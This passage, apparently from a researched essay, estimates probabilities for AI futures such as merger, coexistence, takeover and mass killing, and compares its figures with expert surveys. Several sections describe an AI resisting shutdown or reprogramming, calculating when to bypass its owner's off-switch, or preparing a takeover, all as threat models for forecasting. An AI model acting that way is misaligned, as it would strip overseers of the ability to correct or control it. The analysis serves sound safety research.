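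Merger counts as an outcome on the six-outcome list if merged people hold a substantial share of power, even if most people never merge. A few million rich and influential people might be enough. This makes merger more likely than you would guess from the polls, but less like the shared project Altman described.

### Whether the person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), warns that a person who tries to merge with AI may die and leave something else behind. She objects to the view, common among enthusiasts, that a person is a pattern of information that could run on a computer as well as in a brain, because a pattern can have copies. If a machine scans Alice without harming her and starts two emulations, all three have Alice's pattern, but they can't all be the same individual. The original Alice would have no reason to think that she had moved into the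 computer, and destroying her brain during the scan wouldn't change that.

Enhancement raises the same worry even when nothing is copied. If a person is their pattern of memories, habits and ways of thinking, a change large enough to make them superintelligent may destroy that pattern. Schneider doesn't claim to know how much change a person can survive, but she thinks people shouldn't risk their lives on a theory of personal identity that philosophers haven't settled.

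David Chalmers, another philosopher, gave the standard reply in a 2010 paper on the singularity. Suppose doctors replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months the whole brain is artificial. He seems to survive the first month, since people survive the loss of far more tissue in a stroke, and each later month is just like it, so he seems to survive the whole replacement. Chalmers also argues that it would be very odd for the man's consciousness to fade while he sincerely insisted that nothing had changed.

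Small steps can still add up to a large change, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Perhaps each month preserves only 99% of what matters. Derek Parfit argued that survival can be a matter of degree, and that we should care less than we do about whether the later person is strictly the same one. Pearce would reject the reply for another reason. He thinks digital circuits can't support a unified mind.

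The reply also doesn't fully cover merger. Chalmers imagined replacements that do the same job as the original tissue, but merger is supposed to make people vastly more intelligent, which means adding parts that do a different job. Even if a person would survive 100 months of exact replacement, they might not survive adding the grain of sand.

Some critics think humanity as a whole would not survive either. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that Altman's utopia would itself mean our extinction. Pearce is untroubled by a similar prospect and compares it to children growing up. People who reject that comparison have a good reason to refuse consent.

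### Which comes first

If superintelligence arrives before people can connect their brains deeply to AI, merger can't protect anyone from a takeover. A misaligned AI would have no need to share power with people who hadn't yet merged. If the AI were safe, it could probably develop better brain interfaces and emulation much faster than human scientists, and anyone who wanted to could then merge. Merger could therefore follow coexistence after a safe transition.

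Advanced AI looks much more likely to arrive before merger than after it. Even Kurzweil, an optimist about brain technology, expects human-level AI by 2029 and brain connections only in the decade after. Merge Labs talks about decades. AI companies already sell agents that complete long tasks, while brain implants are still helping patients move cursors. Progress in AI would also speed up brain research, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says AI will accelerate the company's work in bioengineering, neuroscience and device design. But this does little to change the order, because the more a brain interface depends on advanced AI, the more likely that AI is to exist first.

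Bostrom adds that a crash programme to emulate the brain could backfire. Researchers who understood some of the brain's methods, but couldn't yet copy a whole brain, might use those methods to build a new kind of AI. A programme meant to get human minds into computers first would then have made inhuman AI arrive sooner.

A long halt in AI development, whether from a treaty or technical failure, could reverse the order. Yudkowsky, who wants such a halt, has suggested using the time to make people smarter, and over several decades even Pearce's slow biological route might contribute. Brain technology could also advance faster than expected. The clearest sign would be a trial in which healthy people with a brain connection did much better at difficult work than equally skilled people who used the same AI through a screen. No published trial has shown this. For emulation, the sign to look for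 is an emulated mouse that remembers a maze the original mouse learned. If either happened while AI was still clearly below human level, merger would deserve a much higher probability, and Altman's argument would be worth taking seriously as a safety plan.

### A probability for merger

Since merger will most likely come after superintelligence, its probability depends first on the transition going well. The other steps in this estimate are illustrative judgements, and each assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

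| Step, by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists, without a billion-death war over AI or a takeover | 70% |
| Deep brain connections or emulation work in people | 70% |
| Enough people adopt them to form an important group | 50% |
| That group holds a substantial share of power | 40% |

Multiplying these gives 9.8%. Merger before superintelligence, or without it, adds perhaps another percentage point, so a fair working estimate is about 10%.

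The last two steps are the least certain, because they depend on what people would want in a world nobody has seen. A forecaster who put them at 25% and 20% would get about a 2% chance of merger, and one who put them at 80% and 65% would get about 25%. The 40% for the final step is fairly low because a safe superintelligence would give unmodified people most of the benefits they might seek from merging, including cures, wealth and expert advice. If unmodified people kept control while a minority uploaded or added implants, the outcome would be coexistence.

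## Estimate the chance of coexistence

If superintelligence arrives without a war or a takeover, and few people choose to merge with it, the outcome is coexistence as long as most people are secure. They could be secure if the AI follows human direction, rules them kindly, bargains with them under a shared law, or leaves for space.

These arrangements would fail for different reasons. For example, proof that people can never control a superintelligence would rule out human direction, but people might still be safe if it ruled kindly or traded honestly with them.

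### AI that stays under human direction

The best-known design comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose *Human Compatible* describes the problem as keeping absolute power over machines more powerful than people. He blames the habit of giving machines a fixed objective, because a capable machine will pursue a badly chosen objective just as it would a good one. In his design, the machine tries to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people do.

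The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10, and only the owner knows which. If the machine acts without asking, the plan is worth on average:

(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2

If it lets her stop a bad plan, the average rises:

(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

A machine that wants what its owner wants should therefore leave the switch alone.

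This reason weakens as the machine learns. Once it is 99.9% sure that a plan is good, acting alone is worth 9.98 points. If it also thinks that its owner misjudges 5% of plans, asking her is worth only about 9.5, so it does better by acting alone. That's harmless only if the machine has understood her correctly, so the design still depends on whether training can instil adequate values. It also leaves open whose preferences count, since the machine's owner could be a dictator.

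### AI that rules kindly

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to today's AI, thinks attempts to keep machines permanently subservient will fail, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" instead at a conference in August 2025. His model is a mother and her baby, in which the baby guides the more intelligent mother.

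Hinton sees replacement as the alternative to AI with maternal instincts. ABC 17 News quotes him as saying: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He expects that most AI mothers would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die. This is a good answer to the worry that a superintelligence could rewrite its own values, since a mind that cares about people has a reason to go on caring. But that still leaves some that would remove the instinct, and the others would have to restrain them. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) reports that he was still defending the idea in December, but nobody has shown how to build such an instinct.

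The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, called his proposal "the wrong way to frame it". One objection is that children grow up and take charge of their own lives, but humanity might never do so under a superintelligent mother. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recounts three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished in 2024. AI might exercise power over people (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). A kind AI ruler could avoid incapacitating people, but it would still disenfranchise them.

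People who accepted such a ruler would still count as coexisting with it. They could not remove it if its kindness proved mistaken or temporary, so the outcome depends almost entirely on getting its values right before it takes charge.

### AI that bargains under a shared law

A third possibility is that AI doesn't share human goals but gains more from peace than from war. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes this unlikely. AI systems are property, so a company can switch them off or reprogram them. If an AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and the company could have one whose goals overlap by 80%, the company has every reason to make the change and the AI has every reason to resist.

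Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Here is an illustration, with the people's score first in each pair:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people score 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, people score 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. The AI faces the same choice, so both sides attack and score 1, although both would have scored 3 if neither had attacked.

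Salib and Goldstein would give advanced AI the rights that corporations have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might then sell people a cancer cure in return for computing power. Courts could enforce billions of small deals like this, and each side would lose the future profits if it destroyed the other. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. Threats of punishment would do little to deter an AI that already expects to be switched off, since it has little left to lose. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because people couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AI grew more capable, and it would help the AI only at people's expense.

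In the illustration, suppose trade adds 4 points to each side's score when both are peaceful. Peace now gives each side 7 points, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so a side that expects one will strike first. Trade makes peace possible between parties who trust each other a little, but that trust has to come from something other than trade.

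The plan would also be hard to start, because AI companies would have to give up ownership of their most valuable products. A misaligned AI could also spend its earnings on preparing a takeover. Salib and Goldstein want these rights as a foundation for further laws, including legal duties for AI, and don't claim that the rights would remove the danger.

### AI that leaves for space

De Garis offers the Terrans one comfort, which is that artilects might lose interest in people and leave for space. Moravec predicted a temporary calm, which according to Finney would last while the AIs' own skills matured. De Garis expected more violence. He thought the Terrans would chase the Cosmists into space to destroy them, while the Cosmists armed themselves as fast as they could.

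Departure would protect people only if the AI preferred distant resources to the earth and the Sun, and kept preferring them as it grew. Because software can copy itself, a departing AI might well leave a copy behind to stop people from building a rival. If it left no copy, people could build another superintelligence and face the same danger again. Departure is the least promising of the four arrangements, since it depends on a preference that nobody plans to give an AI.

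### What trade guarantees

Peace through trade requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they will for much longer than many expect, even if AI becomes better at everything. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, an idea the economist David Ricardo popularised in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade whenever they give up different amounts of one good to make another, even if one of them makes both goods faster.

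Suppose an AI and a human can each make doses of medicine or repair machines:

| | Doses an hour | Repairs an hour | Cost of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 doses |
| Human | 1 | 2 | Half a dose |

In a ten-hour day, a human who works alone and splits the time equally between the two jobs gets 5 doses and 10 repairs. Suppose the human and the AI trade at 2 doses per repair. The human does 20 repairs, keeps 10 and trades the other 10 for 20 doses, 15 more than when working alone. The AI gives up 20 doses for those 10 repairs. Doing them itself would have taken time in which it could make 100 doses, so it gains 80. Both are better off, although the AI is a thousand times faster at one job and fifty times faster at the other.

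The human's gain from trade may not be enough to live on. The AI will never pay more than 10 doses for a repair, so the human can't earn more than 200 doses a day. Suppose the land that grows the human's food rents for 10 doses a day. If the AI then becomes a thousand times more productive at both jobs, it still gives up 10 doses to do a repair itself, so the human's maximum stays at 200. But the land may now be worth a thousand times as much to the AI. If so, the rent rises to 10,000 doses a day, and the human starves despite still gaining from trade.

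The chance of coexistence therefore depends heavily on which resource limits the growth of AI. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs if the limit is computing power, because AI would then be too valuable to use for every task. If the limit is land or energy, people would have to bid against AI for the resources they need to live. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland and pasture per person. Solar panels over half of that area would supply roughly 120 kilowatts, enough to run dozens of today's AI chips. Most people could not outbid the owner of those chips for the land.

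Ricardo's argument also assumes that each side keeps what it owns. In the example, the AI gains 80 doses a day from trade. If it could seize the human's land and energy and use them to run for one more hour a day, it would gain 1,000 doses a day, so comparative advantage gives it no reason not to seize them.

### The fate of working horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that a technology made redundant. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Comparative advantage held throughout this decline, but the economic historian Gregory Clark observed in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that although there was always some wage at which owners would have kept all the horses at work, it didn't cover their feed.

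The best reply is that horses, unlike people, couldn't own property, vote or sue. People can live without wages if they have other income, as pensioners do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, the ease of copying them may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over.

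This answers the claim that people must starve once nobody needs their work. But it protects only people who own capital, and the poorer half of American households hold only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth. Everyone else would depend on taxes and on the people who set them. The reply also conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's plan, since capital income stays with people most reliably if AI owns nothing. And it depends on property rights holding against a party much stronger than the owners.

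### Whether war would cost too much

Economists have a general reason to expect bargains. War destroys things, so both sides can usually find a settlement that leaves them better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard version in 1995. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning everything, and let *a* be the cost of war to the AI, as a share of what is at stake. The AI will accept any deal that gives it at least *p* − *a*, so the most that people can get by bargaining is:

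1 − *p* + *a*

| | AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | The most people can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| AI ahead | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| AI far ahead | 99% | 1% | 2% |
| No contest | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

A peaceful deal exists in every row, but people's share shrinks towards nothing as the gap grows. Even 0.02% of the solar system's resources would make everyone rich, but each row shows the best terms people could get, and the AI could insist on much worse ones.

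Deals can also fail when the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose people think the odds are even and expect war to do them damage worth 20% of the stake. They will refuse any share below 30%. If the AI puts its chances at 99% and its damage at 1%, it will demand at least 98%. These minimum shares add up to 128%, so no deal can satisfy both sides.

Shifting power causes a worse problem. If the AI will be much stronger next year, it can't credibly promise to honour this year's terms. People who foresee this have a reason to fight now, which is also how the Terrans reason.

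The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in *Raid or Trade?* (1994) that white settlers in America mostly bought land from Native nations while fighting was expensive, and took it by force once a standing army made fighting cheap. This is a grim precedent for coexistence, because years of profitable trade did not protect the weaker party after the balance of power changed.

Robin Hanson, another economist, has the best answer to this. Many AI systems would need property law to keep peace among themselves, and robbing people might undermine the law they all relied on. This could protect people too weak to protect themselves. However, slave societies strictly enforced contracts among free people while denying slaves any rights, so a stable legal system can exclude a whole class. Hanson's argument works best if people and AI share the same courts and kinds of property from the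 start, which is a good reason to take Salib and Goldstein's proposal seriously while the two sides are still close in power.

### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose their security without a war or a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, cultures need people to pass them on, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer depend on people and may gradually stop doing what people want.

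In the economy, people lose their wages and then their part in business decisions, because a firm that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people give up their judgement to AI, predicts that workers will compete first with human-AI teams, and only later with AI working alone.

In culture, AI writes more of what people read and watch, and more often serves as a friend and adviser. Ideas that harmed their followers used to die out, or at least spread less, because a society needed healthy, productive members. That limit disappears once machines do the productive work.

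A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please voters, and automated police can deal with protests. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, compares this with states that live on oil. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about the last two. Many Saudi citizens live comfortably but have little say in how the country is run, so a state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still pay them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which fits well with the paper's main recommendation, to introduce the tax early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

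The three losses can reinforce one another. People with less money have less political influence, a government that ignores them won't protect their income, and a culture full of AI may persuade them that none of this matters. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, said in an August 2025 interview that this could happen even if every AI faithfully followed the goals of the people operating it.

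### Whether the drift would go all the way

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everybody would. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI is honest and obedient, it will warn them when they are about to lose control, and they will want to keep it. The essay therefore expects gradual disempowerment to leave power with a small elite, unless the AI is misaligned. It guesses that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Given the 10% estimate for takeover, that would be about 1%.

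Kulveit's side can reply that leaders are less free than they look. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. A chief executive who refuses to automate may soon lose the job to someone who will. But the British example also supports the critics, because people noticed when kings lost their power. Parliament fought and beheaded one king and later drove out another.

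The essay also argues that people with money will still decide what culture sells, but this underrates how much culture shapes what people want to buy. It is more convincing when it argues that people can benefit from handing decisions to a trustworthy AI, as patients benefit from a good doctor. It also argues that slow problems will give people time to respond. Kulveit answered replies of this sort in February 2025 in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. He compares them to a shell game, in which someone who worries about the economy trusts the state to fix it, while someone who worries about the state trusts voters or markets. Each may be relying on an institution that is failing at the same time.

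Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario portrays people as too passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck partly over AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, with Europe's welfare states perhaps absorbing job losses better than the United States. The polls in which most Americans want slower AI development support his objection, because they show resistance forming early.

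But the writers had leverage because the studios still needed them. Workers can't win a strike if nobody needs their work, and the machine breakers lost. Resistance will be most effective before AI replaces people, and it may not be peaceful. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. These camps resemble the Cosmists and Terrans, but they fight over jobs and power rather than humanity's place in the cosmos. If he is right, gradual disempowerment becomes less likely and civil conflict more likely.

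On the six-outcome list, a gradual loss of human influence could count as AI rule, or as part of the remainder if a small elite keeps control. It may still count as coexistence if people willingly hand over most decisions and remain secure.

### Beginning and lasting

Coexistence can begin only if AI is trustworthy enough, or people are strong enough, that nobody seizes power while superintelligence is arriving. Most people must also have something that protects them afterward, such as property, a vote that counts or a ruler who cares about them.

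For coexistence to last, that protection has to survive after people stop being useful. An AI under human direction must keep deferring even when it knows better, and its owners must not turn it on everyone else. An AI that rules kindly must stay kind each time it revises its own design. A bargain must hold after one side no longer needs it, and an AI that has left for space must not return to claim the Sun. People also need a way to recover from mistakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring it, and warns that they might keep formal authority after losing actual control.

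A good beginning is therefore only modest evidence of a good future. The evidence about the beginning comes from training methods, tests and the conduct of a few companies. The evidence about lasting comes from the history of property, democracy and treaties between unequal powers. The forecast needs a separate figure for each. The first figure below is the one used for merger, and the rest are illustrative judgements of the same kind:

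| Step, by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists, without a billion-death war over AI or a takeover | 70% |
| Most people are secure at the beginning | 85% |
| They are still secure in 2100 | 80% |
| Merged people do not hold a substantial share of power | 85% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 40%. A forecaster who put the two middle steps at 60% and 50% would get 18%, and one who put both at 95% would get 54%.

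The 2100 deadline makes coexistence look safer than it may be. If superintelligence arrived in 2040 and coexistence had an 80% chance of lasting until 2100, the risk of it ending would average about 0.4% a year. At that rate, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 2%. The yearly risk could fall if people and AI built institutions that both wanted to keep, or rise as the gap in power widened.

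## Combine the estimates and compare them with expert panels

The estimates so far are for separate questions, so they may not add up to 100%. A probability tree fixes this by putting the questions in order. At each fork, the forecaster divides the remaining probability, so no future is counted twice.

### Building the tree

These inputs are illustrative round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to follow. The takeover figure is about twice what the evidence so far supports.

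| Question, by 2100 | Chance of yes |
|---|---|
| Does a war over AI kill at least a billion people? | 2% |
| If not, does anyone build superintelligence? | 90% |
| If so, does misaligned AI take over? | 25% |
| If it takes over, do more than half of people die? | 50% |
| If it doesn't, do merged people hold a substantial share of power? | 30% |

The probability of an outcome is the product of the numbers along the branch that leads to it. For comparison, the last column of the next table shows the working estimates from earlier sections.

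| Outcome | Calculation | Illustrative result | Working estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over AI | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| Mass killing by AI | 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.50 | 11% | 5% |
| AI rule with most people alive | 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.50 | 11% | 5% |
| Merger | 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.30 | 20% | 10% |
| Coexistence | 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.70 | 46% | 40% |
| No superintelligence | 0.98 × 0.10 | 10% | 18% |
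| Remainder | No branch | | 20% |

The illustrative figure for coexistence is too high because it includes every outcome at the last fork except merger. One of those outcomes is a dictatorship run by the few people who control an obedient superintelligence, which should be counted in the remainder.

The working estimates start from a 70% chance that superintelligence exists without a billion-death war over AI or a takeover. War adds 2% and takeover 10%, which leaves 18% for no superintelligence. Merger and coexistence account for 50 of the 70 percentage points, and the other 20 cover futures in which most people are insecure although no misaligned AI has seized power.

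### When mass killing overtakes the other outcomes

Let *t* be the chance of takeover once superintelligence exists, *k* the chance that a takeover kills most people, and *m* the chance of merger if there is no takeover. The chances of avoiding war and of building superintelligence appear in all three branches, so they cancel out. Mass killing is more likely than merger when *tk* is greater than (1 − *t*)*m*, which means:

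*t* > *m* / (*k* + *m*)

It is more likely than coexistence when:

*t* > (1 − *m*) / (*k* + 1 − *m*)

With *m* at 30%, the tipping points are:

| Takeovers that kill most people | Takeover chance at which mass killing overtakes merger | Takeover chance at which it overtakes coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 58% |
| 90% | 25% | 44% |

The bottom row, which is close to what Levin's figures imply, shows how much the death toll matters. Two forecasters who both put takeover at 50% can disagree about which outcome is most likely only because one thinks half of takeovers would kill most people and the other thinks nearly all would. The probability that superintelligence is built at all doesn't affect the ranking of these three outcomes, though people argue about it far more.

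On the working estimates, the chance of takeover given superintelligence is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. Mass killing would become more likely than merger if that chance rose above about 22%, and more likely than coexistence if it rose above about 53%. A 22% chance is well within the range that informed people defend, but 53% requires a view much closer to that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Two ways to get the multiplication wrong

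A forecaster can easily treat linked steps as independent, as Silver did with Trump's nomination. Suppose she can't decide between two views of AI training and gives each a 50% chance of being right:

| | Chance of takeover | Takeovers that kill most people |
|---|---|---|
| Training mostly works | 5% | 20% |
| Training mostly fails | 45% | 80% |
| Average | 25% | 50% |

Multiplying the averages gives a 12.5% chance of mass killing once superintelligence exists. The right answer is:

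(0.5 × 0.05 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.45 × 0.80) = 18.5%

The averages mislead because a takeover would be strong evidence that training mostly fails. If one happened, she should become 90% confident of that view, so her estimate for mass killing given takeover should be 74%, not 50%. The link is plausible in practice too, since an AI whose training failed badly enough for it to seize power may be less likely to care even slightly about people. Before filling in each number in a tree, it helps to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and ask what else would then probably be true.

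The other common error is to set many steps slightly too low. Most people are reluctant to write 95% for anything about the future, so they move each answer towards the middle. If six steps are each 90% likely, the whole chain has a 53% chance. Lowering each step to 80% cuts that to 26%, even though each answer looks reasonable on its own.

This affects hopeful outcomes as much as frightening ones. The working estimate for coexistence is the product of four numbers, two of them guesses about whether most people would be secure. Raising those two by five percentage points each would lift coexistence from about 40% to about 46% and shrink the 20% remainder by the same amount. Part of that remainder may therefore reflect cautious guessing rather than any real danger of dictatorship.

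Estimating the total directly, instead of step by step, helps check for both errors. Several groups have done this for the dangerous outcomes.

### Who was asked what

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, meaning people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or extinction risks in general. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

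| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe on the first of these scales at 4%, nearly twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe. Their AI estimates were low partly because they doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon enough. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070, and their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

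AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, surveys a much larger set of people, the researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It has run four of these surveys since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. The latest results came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, says the researchers gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

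The median had doubled in a year, while the mean moved much less because it already included a minority of very high answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their answers to the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

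People who lead work on AI safety are more worried. Before an invitation-only summit in February 2026, 59 of them gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was the larger danger, though not necessarily a bad future.

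The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest panel figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, with separate questions for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

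| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid world, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. The experts also gave about a one-in-four chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast supports giving the remainder a substantial probability, since a government that no longer answers to its citizens might use an obedient superintelligence against them.

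### Setting the panels beside the tree

None of the panels used the six outcomes, so each comparison is loose. The last column shows the nearest working estimate.

| Who answered, and when | Question | Median | Nearest working estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 2% to 3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 3% | 2% to 3% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 10% (takeover) |
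| AI-safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 10% (takeover) |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% | 5% (mass killing) |

The working estimates fall near the middle of these answers. The match with the AI researchers' answers is less exact than it looks, because their question covers more than takeover. It arguably includes a dictator using AI to permanently disempower everyone else, and it might include a human group using AI to cause extinction. Many of the researchers would presumably have given lower numbers for takeover alone.

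Likewise, the 2026 panel's threshold of 10% of humanity is much lower than the half required for mass killing. An AI that killed a billion people would meet the panel's threshold but not the one for mass killing. The five-year limit makes the panel's definition narrower, since a slow extermination might never meet it.

Platforms where anyone can forecast give another comparison. On Metaculus, 230 forecasters had divided their probability among Aaronson and Barak's five worlds by July 2025, with a deadline of 2050:

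| World | Is there superintelligence? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Futurama | No | 27.1% |
| AI-Dystopia | No | 24.7% |
| Singularia | Yes | 20% |
| Paperclipalypse | Yes | 16.5% |
| AI-Fizzle | No | 11.8% |

By October 2025, with 245 participants, Metaculus showed Futurama at 29.9%, AI-Dystopia at 26.3% and Singularia at 18.3%. In July, the three worlds without superintelligence totaled 64%, far more than the 10% or 18% in the tree. The earlier deadline explains some of this gap.

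The forecasters gave much worse odds than the illustrative tree for what happens if superintelligence arrives. They gave Paperclipalypse 16.5 of the 36.5 percentage points assigned to the two worlds with superintelligence, or 45%, compared with 12.5% for mass killing in the tree. But Metaculus had put AI extinction by 2100 at only 1.9%, according to Hadshar's comparison after the 2022 tournament. News about AI alone can't easily explain a rise from 1.9% by 2100 to 16.5% by 2050. The format probably matters, because people who see five options tend to start near 20% for each.

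*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a test that put the AI Impacts question to 241 large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from 33 developers. Their answers should not count as another panel that agrees with the researchers. The models learned from human writing, which includes plenty of discussion of these same surveys, so they may largely repeat human answers.

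### How far to trust the numbers

The superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolve within about two years, so their record is little evidence of how well they can forecast 2100. Tetlock, whose research identified them, was sceptical that longer-range forecasts would be useful. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to learn whose judgement to trust, although the tournament's questions for 2024 and 2030 will eventually provide some evidence.

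Forecasting contests normally pay people for being right, which can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect the prize. The same problem affects Paperclipalypse on Metaculus. A forecaster who cares about their score has no reason to give it any probability, since they can score points only if one of the other worlds occurs.

The tournament dealt with this through reciprocal scoring. For dates after 2030, participants predicted what the other forecasters would say, and those who predicted best earned more. The best fifth of superforecasters by this measure put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. These results are a weak reason to favour low numbers. The expert figure comes from five people, and the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to each other.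 People who are good at predicting their colleagues' answers may not be much better at predicting extinction.

Wording can also change the answers enormously. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised everyone there. He expected a smaller effect among experts, who already had views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is likely, but even a thousandfold difference would matter.

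The wording of a question also affects AI researchers' forecasts. Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later, even though the two questions are nearly the same. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found a gap of more than 69 years for a similar pair of questions in an earlier round.

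#### Who chooses to answer

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and AI Impacts got replies from only 10% of the researchers it contacted. If researchers who give at least a 10% risk had been three times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 26% of those contacted, rather than the 51% found among those who replied, and the median estimate would fall below 10%. A bias that large seems unlikely, because AI Impacts presented the survey as being about AI progress in general. The sample also probably has too few people from the companies that build the most capable systems, since those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

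Selection bias is a much bigger problem with the 59 safety leaders. People who think the danger is small rarely spend their careers on it or get invited to a summit about it, so the leaders' 25% shows how worried the field is and shouldn't count as a neutral estimate. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject is an even more extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer before the event fell between 40% and 60%.

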